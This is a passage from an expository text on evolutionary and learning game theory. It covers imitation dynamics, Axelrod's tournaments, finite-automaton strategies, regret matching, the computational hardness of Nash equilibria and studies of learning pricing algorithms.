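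These results weaken the claim that evolution makes everyone behave as if rational, but only for populations whose mix of strategies keeps changing or whose members follow unusual rules of imitation. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice that a strategy is dominated should stop using it, but they doubt that people in large, complicated games always notice.

### Habits instead of genes

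Economists who use these models usually replace inheritance with imitation. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that one simple imitation rule leads to the replicator dynamic. Under this rule, each person occasionally picks someone else at random and compares that person's latest payoff with her own. If the other person earned more, she copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

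To see why, take strategies i and j, with i earning more. Users of j meet users of i at a rate proportional to x_i × x_j and switch at a rate proportional to F_i − F_j. Adding up the gains and losses of strategy i over all the others gives x_i times the sum of x_j(F_i − F_j), which is x_i(F_i − F̄). Players can follow this rule without knowing the game, but they must be able to see and compare payoffs. Models of imitation therefore normally use material payoffs, such as money or crop yields, instead of payoffs that represent only one person's ranking of outcomes.

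Maynard Smith doubted that his theory applied to economics. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he explained that it depends on heredity, with success in the game determining how many offspring an animal has and the offspring resembling their parent. "I can't see that that assumption really holds in economics," he said. A successful trader's children may become dentists, and her competitors may not know what made her successful.

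Binmore's answer, in *Playing Fair* (1994), relies on memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for ideas and habits that people pick up by imitation or teaching. Memes compete, since someone who sees that a neighbour's rule of thumb works better than her own may adopt it. Over time, the rules that remain are those whose users behave much as economic man would. This let Binmore keep the model of the maximising player while admitting that people rarely calculate.

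The economist Robert Sugden objected in *The Evolutionary Turn in Game Theory* (2001) that this assumes what needs to be shown. A gene's success is the number of its copies, and a meme's success could be defined in the same way. But nothing guarantees that the memes with the most copies are the ones that best serve the people who hold them. Rumours and useless diets, for example, spread very well. Whether the most copied memes are also the most useful depends on how people pick up ideas, which has to be found out by observation.

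People who copy only successful neighbours may still not copy the strategy that is best on average. Suppose that one crop always earns a farmer 2, while another earns 3 or nothing with equal chances, an average of 1.5. Schlag's rule favours the first crop because its average is higher. But farmers who looked at several neighbours and copied whoever had earned the most would often copy a lucky grower of the risky crop, so that crop could spread despite its lower average.

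Sugden is therefore right that the theory of memes cannot replace evidence about imitation. Binmore's argument is strongest where many people face the same problem repeatedly and can see how well others are doing. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Newton, 2018) describes recent models in which the rules of copying are themselves subject to selection, but this leaves open what selects the rules.

### Conventions and mistakes

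In HiLo, the replicator dynamic leaves a population at Low if it starts there. The economist H. Peyton Young asked in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) what happens in the very long run if people occasionally make mistakes. In his model, each person looks at a sample of recent plays and chooses the best response to it, but sometimes chooses at random instead. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the society spends at it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

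Suppose each sample contains ten plays. High is the best response if it makes up more than a third of the sample, so four mistakes can start a move from Low to High, while a move from High to Low takes seven. If each choice has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance that four particular choices are all mistakes is one in 100 million, and for seven it is one in 100 trillion. A move to High is therefore roughly a million times more likely than a move back, and High is the stochastically stable convention.

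The favoured convention need not be the better one. Suppose Low gave a payoff of 1.5 whatever the other person did. High would then be the best response only if it made up more than three quarters of the sample. Three mistakes would be enough to move the society from High to Low, but it would take eight to move it back. The society would spend nearly all its time at Low, although everyone would have higher payoffs at High.

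Young's players need only a few records and their own payoffs, not common knowledge or a theory of one another. But change can be very slow. An event with a chance of one in 100 million may not happen within the life of any society, and larger samples make the wait longer. The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can come much faster when people respond mainly to a few neighbours, because a small group can then switch and spread its convention outwards.

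### Human populations in the laboratory

In hawk-dove, the same payoffs should lead to different behaviour in one population than in two, among people as well as animals. Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman tested this in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011). Participants played for 120 seconds at a time, could switch whenever they liked and earned money continuously. When they all belonged to one population, the share of hawks came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters divided the same people into two populations that played only against each other, one moved towards hawk and the other towards dove. The payoff table alone cannot explain the difference, since all three equilibria exist in both cases.

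Timothy Cason, Friedman and Ed Hopkins looked for cycles among groups of eight people playing a rock-paper-scissors game (*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, 2014). Each person earned money continuously according to how her action did against the whole group, and a coloured map on her screen showed how much each choice would currently earn. When the software let people change their mix of actions only gradually, the group moved in clear cycles in the direction the theory predicts. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, there was little or no cycling. Averaged over time, play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium in all three versions.

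These experiments support the idea that populations shift gradually towards strategies that currently earn higher payoffs, but they are not evidence of imitation or heredity. Players in the second experiment could see the payoffs of every option, so they had no need to copy anyone.

For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou divided 360 students into groups of six, whose members played in random pairs for 300 rounds. Overall, the students played each action about a third of the time, as equilibrium predicts. Yet the groups cycled slowly from rock to paper to scissors, which the researchers traced to how players reacted to the previous round, with winners tending to repeat their choice. This pattern was not visible in the overall frequencies, but a player who knew it could have done better than the equilibrium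 strategy.

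## Fixed rules in repeated games

The students who tended to repeat a winning choice in rock-paper-scissors were following a rule about the previous round. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule of this kind that covers every possible history of play. Theorists can write such rules as short programs and study what happens when the programs play each other. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) writes, "There is no need to assume that the players are rational." His players may follow habits, instincts or office procedures, and he applies the same theory to bacteria, which inherit their responses to their chemical surroundings.

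### When retaliation sustains cooperation

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability δ. A player who uses permanent retaliation, also called the grim trigger, cooperates until her partner defects and then defects in every later round.

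If both players use this rule, they cooperate for as long as the game lasts. A player who defects gains 1 in that round, because she gets 3 instead of 2. Her partner then defects for good, so the best she can do is defect as well and get 1 instead of 2, and she loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). At δ = ½ this is 1, so she cannot expect to gain by defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half.

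Two permanent retaliators are then in a Nash equilibrium, although neither cares about the other and both would defect if they played only once. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is, because cooperating with someone who always defects gains nothing. The theory therefore allows selfish players to cooperate but does not predict that they will.

Which rule earns most depends on the partner. The best reply to someone who always defects is to always defect, but the best reply to someone who answers a single defection by defecting forever is never to defect, if the game is likely enough to continue. No rule can be best against both, so the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for one that does well against many partners.

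### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited experts on game theory to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries, from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0.

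Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, Tit for Tat, which was also the shortest program. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with 600 for unbroken mutual cooperation. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places with averages of 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

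One game shows why defecting first lowered a program's score. A program called Joss played like Tit for Tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. It did this to Tit for Tat in round 6. Tit for Tat copied the defection in round 7, Joss copied that in round 8, and the two took turns defecting. Another unprovoked defection by Joss in round 25 led both programs to defect for the rest of the game. Joss finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236.

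Axelrod sent the results to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, and he received 62 entries from six countries. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Under the rules, each round had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, which averaged 151 rounds. Only Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

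Axelrod then simulated further tournaments in which each program's numbers grew in proportion to its score, much as under the replicator dynamic. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As those disappeared, Harrington declined, and it had died out by the thousandth generation. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program.

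He also worked out when a population of Tit for Tat players can resist every other strategy. With his payoffs, someone who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 and loses 3 in the next round, so Tit for Tat resists this only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. For permanent retaliation, a chance of one half is enough, because the punishment never ends.

### A different field of entrants

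Axelrod found evidence that these results depended on which strategies had entered. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament. John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where it finished 24th. One of its opponents there, Tester, began by defecting and, if the other player did not retaliate, went on to defect in every other round. Tester never defected twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliated.

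In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the programs' surviving original code to run the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the runs, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner with different random numbers. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile.

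When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been trained by a computer that repeatedly adjusted them to raise their scores. The trained programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones.

Mistakes also hurt Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident happens. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each then averages 1.5 a round instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the original field a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

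Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 programs at random from a library of 195 and had them play four kinds of tournament, with and without mistakes and with fixed or random length, for 45,600 tournaments in all. No program did well in every kind, and Tit for Tat was not among the top 15 in any. In an earlier version, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table in ordinary tournaments. In most kinds of tournament, the winners cooperated about as often as the average participant. Ten of the top 15 programs in ordinary tournaments had been trained against programs from the same library, which partly explains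 their success there.

The scoring format matters as well. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) kept the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of the time. The program that came second under Axelrod's format won 30 per cent. Tit for Tat can never outscore the partner it is playing, and its lead under Axelrod's format came largely from two weaker programs that did badly against most of its rivals.

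Tit for Tat is therefore a good rule where many others reciprocate, but Axelrod's tournaments do not show that it is the best rule in general, or how a player would come to have one rule rather than another. The programs followed fixed rules, but the experts who wrote them had thought hard about what the others would submit.

### Players as machines

Game theorists have modelled this choice of rule with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state has a move attached to it, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit for Tat needs two states:

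| State | Move | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Stay in Friendly | Go to Hostile |
| Hostile | Defect | Go to Friendly | Stay in Hostile |

Permanent retaliation is the same machine except that it never leaves Hostile. Always defecting takes one state.

The number of states in a machine measures its memory, and limiting that number can make cooperation possible in a game of known length. Without a limit, backward induction rules out cooperation in every round, as it rules out passing in the centipede game. In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that this argument can fail when players have to use machines with a limited number of states.

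In a game of exactly ten rounds against Tit for Tat, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates earns 20. Defecting only in round 10 earns 21, because no round is left for retaliation. Every other pattern earns at most 20. For example, defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 16 + 3 + 1 = 20.

Against Tit for Tat, the only profitable deviation is to defect for the first time in round 10. A machine needs a separate state for each of the ten rounds to do this. While its partner cooperates, it receives the same signal every round, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. If no machine may have more than nine states, two Tit for Tat machines are therefore in equilibrium.

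Two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the limit on states allows cooperation but does not ensure it. The example is also unrealistic for short games, because people can count to ten. Neyman's stronger result for long games is that players can come close to full cooperation even if their machines have many more states than the game has rounds, provided they can choose their machines at random. They can do this by starting with a long random sequence of moves that both must remember, which uses up the states they would need to count rounds.

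*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, doesn't limit the number of states. Players in its endlessly repeated game want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, the one with the fewest states. Two Tit for Tat machines are no longer in equilibrium. They never use the Hostile state, so Row can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and earn just as much. Column's best reply is then to defect in every round.

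Rubinstein also required each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of play. He proved that the players then cannot cooperate in every round, because they would drop any punishing states they stopped using. In 1988, he and Dilip Abreu showed that players who choose their machines once and for all can defect for a few rounds at the start, which uses the punishing states, and cooperate from then on.

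These models use simple machines but assume that sophisticated players choose them. Each player picks the best machine against the other's, and there are about 77 billion billion ways to wire up a machine with nine states, although many of them behave identically. Neyman and Rubinstein relax the assumption that players can carry out any plan, however complicated. They still assume that players choose optimally, but the players now choose rules instead of individual moves.

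### How people respond to the chance of another round

To test the theory on people, experimenters let chance decide after each round whether a game continues. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared such games with games of fixed length that lasted equally long on average. These are the percentages of cooperative choices, as Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, report them:

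| Expected number of rounds | Chance decides the length | Players know the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 27 | 10 |
| 4 | 38 | 21 |

People cooperated more when they might meet again, and the fixed-length games show that this was not just because the games were longer. The 21 per cent cooperation rate in four-round games is higher than backward induction predicts for players who want only money.

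Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, a player may doubt that her partner will cooperate. Suppose Row thinks that her partner uses permanent retaliation with probability p and otherwise always defects. If she uses permanent retaliation herself instead of always defecting, she loses 1 in the first round whichever type she meets, but gains 1 in every later round if her partner is a retaliator. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if p × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. When δ, the chance of another round, is one half, she must be certain that her partner is a retaliator. When δ is three quarters, a probability of one third is enough, and when δ is nine tenths, one ninth is enough.

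Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), had people play many repeated games one after another. Where no equilibrium supports cooperation, it declined to low levels with experience. Where one does, people only sometimes learned to cooperate. Cooperation was not guaranteed even where Row should cooperate at p = ½. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments and likewise found that cooperation is more common where an equilibrium supports it, but that this alone is not enough for most people to cooperate.

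Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. The experiments make it more useful. They suggest that meeting the threshold of one half is close to a necessary condition for experienced players to cooperate. How much a player can doubt the other's cooperation and still do better by cooperating seems to be a better predictor of whether they will.

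### Inferring the rules people use

A cooperation rate does not show which rules people follow, so researchers usually list candidate rules and calculate what each would have done in every round, given the partner's earlier moves. If a partner defects only in round 3, a Tit for Tat player defects in round 4 and cooperates from round 5, a permanent retaliator defects from round 4 on, and someone who always defects does so from round 1.

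People make mistakes, so the method assumes that each choice has a probability h of departing from the person's rule. If someone's choices match a rule in m of n rounds, the probability of those choices under that rule is (1 − h)^m × h^(n − m). The researcher averages this probability over the candidate rules, weighting each rule by the share of people thought to use it, and then finds the shares and the value of h that make everyone's observed choices most probable.

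The method cannot distinguish Tit for Tat from permanent retaliation when a partner never defects, because both rules then lead to the same choices. Its estimates also depend on which rules the researcher lists, because a rule left off the list cannot receive a share.

To check the statistical method, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people for their rules directly. In an experiment first described in *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma* (2010), participants designed strategies that then played in their place. Asking for a strategy had a negligible effect on how people behaved. The published version, *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), reports that most of the strategies people chose were always defecting, Tit for Tat or permanent retaliation. Few people chose win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid well and changes one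 that did not, although theorists had argued in its favour. When the researchers applied the statistical method to the round-by-round choices, it recovered the chosen strategies fairly well.

A machine with one or two states can follow any of the three popular rules, which fits the idea that people prefer rules that need little memory. But people's choice of rule varied systematically with the payoffs and the chance of another round. So someone who follows a fixed rule within a game may still have chosen it because they expected it to do well.

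How well people choose is less clear. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) notes that a significant proportion of people always defect even when permanent retaliation could be an equilibrium. Some may doubt that their partners will cooperate, in which case defecting can be a best response, and others may not have worked out what cooperation would earn. Their choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Duffy and colleagues had people play against robots, whose rule an experimenter can fix in advance.

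## Learning by trial and error

A Tit for Tat player responds to her partner's last move, but she keeps following the rule even when it gives her poor results. Most people change their approach when it isn't working. Theorists model this with players who repeat a game many times and adjust to their results without solving the game.

### Learning from a tally

In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that her opponent will choose each action as often as he has in the past, and chooses her best response. She has to know her own payoffs and keep a tally of his actions, but she does not consider what he wants. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that if one player gains what the other loses, the overall frequencies of their actions approach an equilibrium.

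Players can choose each action as often as they would in equilibrium and still never coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet each day at one of two cafés, North or South, and each goes where the other has gone more often. Ann starts with a slight hunch that Ben will be at North, and Ben with an equally slight hunch that Ann will be at South, so they miss each other on the first day. On the second, each goes where the other was the day before, and they miss each other again. Their tallies are then even, so they follow their hunches again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each visits each café half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they never meet.

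In other games even the frequencies never settle. Lloyd Shapley found the classic example in 1964. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a tie or a loss scores 0, and the only equilibrium is still to play each action a third of the time. Suppose Row starts with rock and Column with paper, and a player who finds two actions equally good keeps the current one. Row switches to scissors after one round, Column switches to rock two rounds later, Row switches to paper four rounds after that, and so on. Each player has an ever longer record to outweigh, so the runs between switches last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. The latest run always makes up about a third of all play or more, so the overall frequencies keep swinging. Together the players score more than they would in equilibrium, because one of them wins every round, while a third of equilibrium rounds are ties.

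Reinforcement learning requires less of the player. In the version the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, she gives each action a score and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their scores. After each round, she adds what she earned to the score of the action she took. If left and right both start at 10 and she earns 5 from left, she will choose left next time with probability 15/25, or 60 per cent. She doesn't need to know the payoff table or even that she has an opponent.

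### Three rounds of regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned in the past by always playing it. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) bases a learning rule on a finer measure. For each pair of actions, the player works out how much more she would have earned, averaged over all rounds, if she had played the second instead every time she played the first. With only two actions, the two measures are the same.

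Under a rule called regret matching, a player either repeats her last action or switches to one that she regrets not having played. The probability of each switch is her regret about that action divided by a constant, which must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating her last action. If she has no regrets, she repeats it.

Suppose Rowena and Colin play hawk-dove with the same payoffs as before, where the better reply is always better by exactly 1. Let the constant be 2, and let both start as hawks:

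| Round | Rowena | Colin | Regret of each | Chance that each switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hawk, gets −1 | Hawk, gets −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Dove, gets 1 | Dove, gets 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Hawk, gets 2 | Dove, gets 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, Rowena and Colin would each have earned 1 more as a dove, so each switches with probability one half. Both happen to switch to dove. In round 2, each would have earned 1 more as a hawk, an average of one half over the two rounds. Rowena happens to switch and Colin does not. After round 3, Rowena has played hawk twice. Dove would have earned her 1 more the first time and 1 less the second, so her regret is zero. Colin's regret is also zero, because his two rounds as a dove cancel out in the same way. Both now repeat their choices, and every repetition makes the alternative look worse. They have reached a Nash equilibrium without knowing each other's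 payoffs, though with different luck Colin could have ended up as the hawk.

A variant of the rule shows why regret fades. Let a be the total Rowena would have gained by playing dove whenever she played hawk, and b the total she would have gained by playing hawk whenever she played dove. When both are positive, she plays hawk with probability b/(a + b). Suppose that, given what Colin does next, hawk is worth d more than dove. If she plays hawk, a falls by d, and if she plays dove, b rises by d. The expected change in a² + b² is

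2a(−d) × b/(a + b) + 2bd × a/(a + b) + d² = d².

The first two terms cancel, whatever Colin does. Since d² is 1 in this game, a² + b² grows by no more than 1 a round on average, so the totals grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds they are typically no more than about 100, or 0.01 a round. This holds even if Colin is trying to outwit Rowena.

### Correlated equilibrium

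Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the overall record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. In a two-player game, an imagined referee draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player only her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying the referee is always a best response for a player who expects the other to obey.

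In hawk-dove, the referee might choose hawk-dove, dove-hawk and dove-dove with probability one third each. If the referee tells Rowena to play hawk, she knows that Colin has been told to play dove, so she gets 2 by obeying and 1 by playing dove instead. If the referee tells her to play dove, Colin is equally likely to play hawk or dove. Either action then gives her an expected payoff of one half, so she has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 1, twice as much as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

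Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's instruction carries no information about the other's, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Under the referee's distribution, the players both play dove a third of the time and never both play hawk. Even a lottery over this game's Nash equilibria cannot produce that, because those two outcomes are equally likely in each of them.

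The players in the theorem have no referee, but the history they all see can coordinate them in a similar way. If Rowena has no regrets, then over the rounds in which she played hawk, dove would not have given her a higher average payoff, and over the rounds in which she played dove, hawk would not have either. These are the conditions for obeying a referee who picks a past round at random and privately tells each player to repeat the move they made in it.

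The theorem describes the record of play as a whole, not any particular stretch of it. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) shows simulated players in matching pennies whose averages over 200 rounds stay away from equilibrium for long periods. The result is also weaker for the simpler kind of regret when there are more than two actions, because play then reaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide whether to obey an instruction before she hears it (*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2018). Players need very little information, however. A modified rule in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* works for players who know only their own actions and what they have earned.

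### Why learning can miss Nash equilibrium

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* why nobody had found an equally general learning process that leads to Nash equilibrium. They called a process uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current behaviour and her own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled process leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

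One of their examples has three players in a circle with two actions each. Ann wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Cass, and Cass from Ann. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. As in the changed pennies game, a player's equilibrium mixture depends on somebody else's payoffs, and Ann's depends on Cass's. After a slight change in Cass's payoffs, Ann chooses her first action 51 per cent of the time in equilibrium, while the others still toss fair coins.

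A process that always finds equilibrium must leave Ann at rest there. But her adjustments cannot depend on Cass's payoffs, so in the original game she must also rest at 51 per cent while the others toss fair coins. She therefore does not move back to one half on her own, and the same is true of Ben and Cass. Play can return to equilibrium only through their reactions to one another, and Hart and Mas-Colell showed that if these reactions move play towards equilibrium in one direction, they move it away in another.

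The proof does not assume that players are rational or irrational. Players know their own payoffs and what the others are doing, which is the information that Aumann and Brandenburger's first result requires. This information is enough for rational players to be in equilibrium but not to reach one. Uncoupled processes do converge in some families of games, such as those in which one side gains what the other loses. In these games, a player's own payoffs reveal the other's.

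*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that players who sometimes move at random and remember the last two rounds reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, whenever the game has one. Each player repeats her action if nobody changed action between those two rounds and hers was a best response to the others. Otherwise she picks at random. The players are in effect trying combinations until they find an equilibrium, which could take a very long time in a large game.

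Even a learning process that uses everyone's payoffs cannot always reach equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) considered any process in which the players' current mixtures fully determine what happens next, without chance or memory. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibria form a loop of six straight pieces. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all possible mixtures does not, no continuous process can bring all play to the loop, just as nobody can shrink a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it. The result extends to approximate equilibria. In some games with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, no such process always reaches a state where nobody can gain more than about 0.09 by switching.

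*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) identifies two limits on the part about exact equilibria. The loop depends on a numerical coincidence that almost no game has, and the theorem requires a process to approach all the equilibria in the loop evenly. Without that requirement, a process that picks one equilibrium and heads straight for it works in every game, but the players must find the equilibrium before they can take the first step. Biggar and colleagues' conjecture, which is still open, is that no process with easily computed steps reaches equilibrium in every game unless equilibria are themselves easy to compute.

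### How hard equilibria are to compute

Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no fast way to find it. Computer scientists call a method fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that with four or more players the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, and others soon extended this to two players. In a typical PPAD problem, you are given the start of a path in a network of one-way paths without junctions, and you have to find another end. One must exist, but the path may be extremely long. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would provide a fast method for every problem in the class.

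Daskalakis and colleagues took this as evidence that players would take prohibitively long to reach equilibrium in some games, because a computer could imitate any quick route they took. Their claim concerns the worst cases among large games. Finding the equilibrium of matching pennies takes two lines of algebra, and a computer can quickly find correlated equilibria in any game with a full payoff table.

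The hardness also rests on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems have no fast solution. They would have one if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked answers were easy to solve, but that question was still open in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). In autumn 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a standard conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). The speed-up is slight, however, and the corresponding hypothesis for PPAD already allows for speed-ups of that size (Deng, Li and colleagues, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, 2026).

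Other results of 2026 strengthen the case that equilibria are hard to find. An OpenAI model proved a conjecture known as PCP-for-PPAD. Together with earlier work, this implies that in large networks of players it is hard to find even a state where most players are nearly best-responding. Deng and colleagues showed that if the hypothesis for PPAD holds, then for any margin of error smaller than the whole range of payoffs, there is a fixed number of players for which approximate equilibria are hard to find. With two players, the best fast method guarantees only that neither could gain more than about 31 per cent of the payoff range by switching strategies.

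### How people learn

None of these theorems shows how people adjust. In 1998, Erev and Roth tested reinforcement learning on a new experiment of their own and on every existing one they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. They predicted choices in each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a model with a single parameter predicted choices better than equilibrium did, and its predictions improved when they let the simulated players forget old results and experiment a little.

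Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined reinforcement and fictitious play, a form of belief learning, in a single model in 1999. Suppose a player chooses left and earns 4, when right would have earned her 6. Reinforcement adds 4 to the score of left and nothing to the score of right, while fictitious play in effect credits right with the full 6. Camerer and Ho's model credits right with a fraction δ of the 6. They estimated δ from three sets of experiments and found it was generally around one half, so people seem to learn from what they could have earned, but less than from what they did earn. The combined model generally predicted new choices better than reinforcement or belief learning alone, although belief learning did better in some games where one side gains what the other loses.

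Such comparisons are less decisive than they look. In 2001, Timothy Salmon simulated players whose learning rules he knew and found that the usual statistical methods often could not identify those rules. In 2006, Nathaniel Wilcox showed that fitting one set of parameters to people who differ biases the results towards reinforcement. There is strong evidence that people learn, but weaker evidence about which rule they use.

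### Estimating values without equilibrium

To estimate how much bidders value what they are bidding for, economists usually assume that the bids form an equilibrium and work backward to the values. In 2015, the computer scientists Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos instead assumed that bidders have low regret, and applied their method to Microsoft's auctions for advertisements next to search results.

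In an invented example, an advertiser bids $1 a click and gets 100 clicks for $60. Given the competing bids in that period, a bid of $2 would have got 150 clicks for $140, and a bid of 50 cents would have got 40 clicks for $15. Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser. The advertiser has no regret about passing up the $2 bid if 100v − 60 is at least 150v − 140, which means that v is at most $1.60. It has no regret about passing up the 50-cent bid if v is at least 75 cents. If the economist allows a regret of up to $5, the range widens to between about 67 cents and $1.70. The method gives a range instead of a single value, and the amount by which it widens shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that the bidder has learned well.

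In 2017, Noam Nisan and Gali Noti tested the method of estimating bidders' values by assuming low regret. They ran an advertising auction in which they assigned the participants' values, and the method estimated those values at least as accurately as methods that assume equilibrium. Participants with high values did keep their regret low, but those with low values bid far too much, so even this weaker assumption fails for some people.

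### Pricing algorithms

Sellers increasingly leave prices to programs that learn. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) had simple reinforcement-learning programs compete in a simulated market, where they learned to estimate the long-run profit from each price, given the previous period's prices. With two sellers, profits typically settled 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both returned to high prices, much like retaliators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this behaviour, so it is unclear how often it would happen in real markets. Later work found that high prices do not require retaliation. Eshwar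 Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) proved that if one seller uses any learning rule that guarantees low regret, and the other merely chooses a profitable pattern of prices against it, prices end up close to the monopoly level. In simulated financial markets, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found that some trading programs reached high joint profits by learning to punish rivals, and others did so because a shared learning bias kept them all from trading aggressively.

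## Markets whose traders do not maximise

The trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated at least learned from their results. Some economists have asked how much a market's behaviour would change if its traders did not learn at all. If prices and sales stayed much the same, a theory could predict them correctly even if it described every buyer and seller wrongly.

### Acting as if

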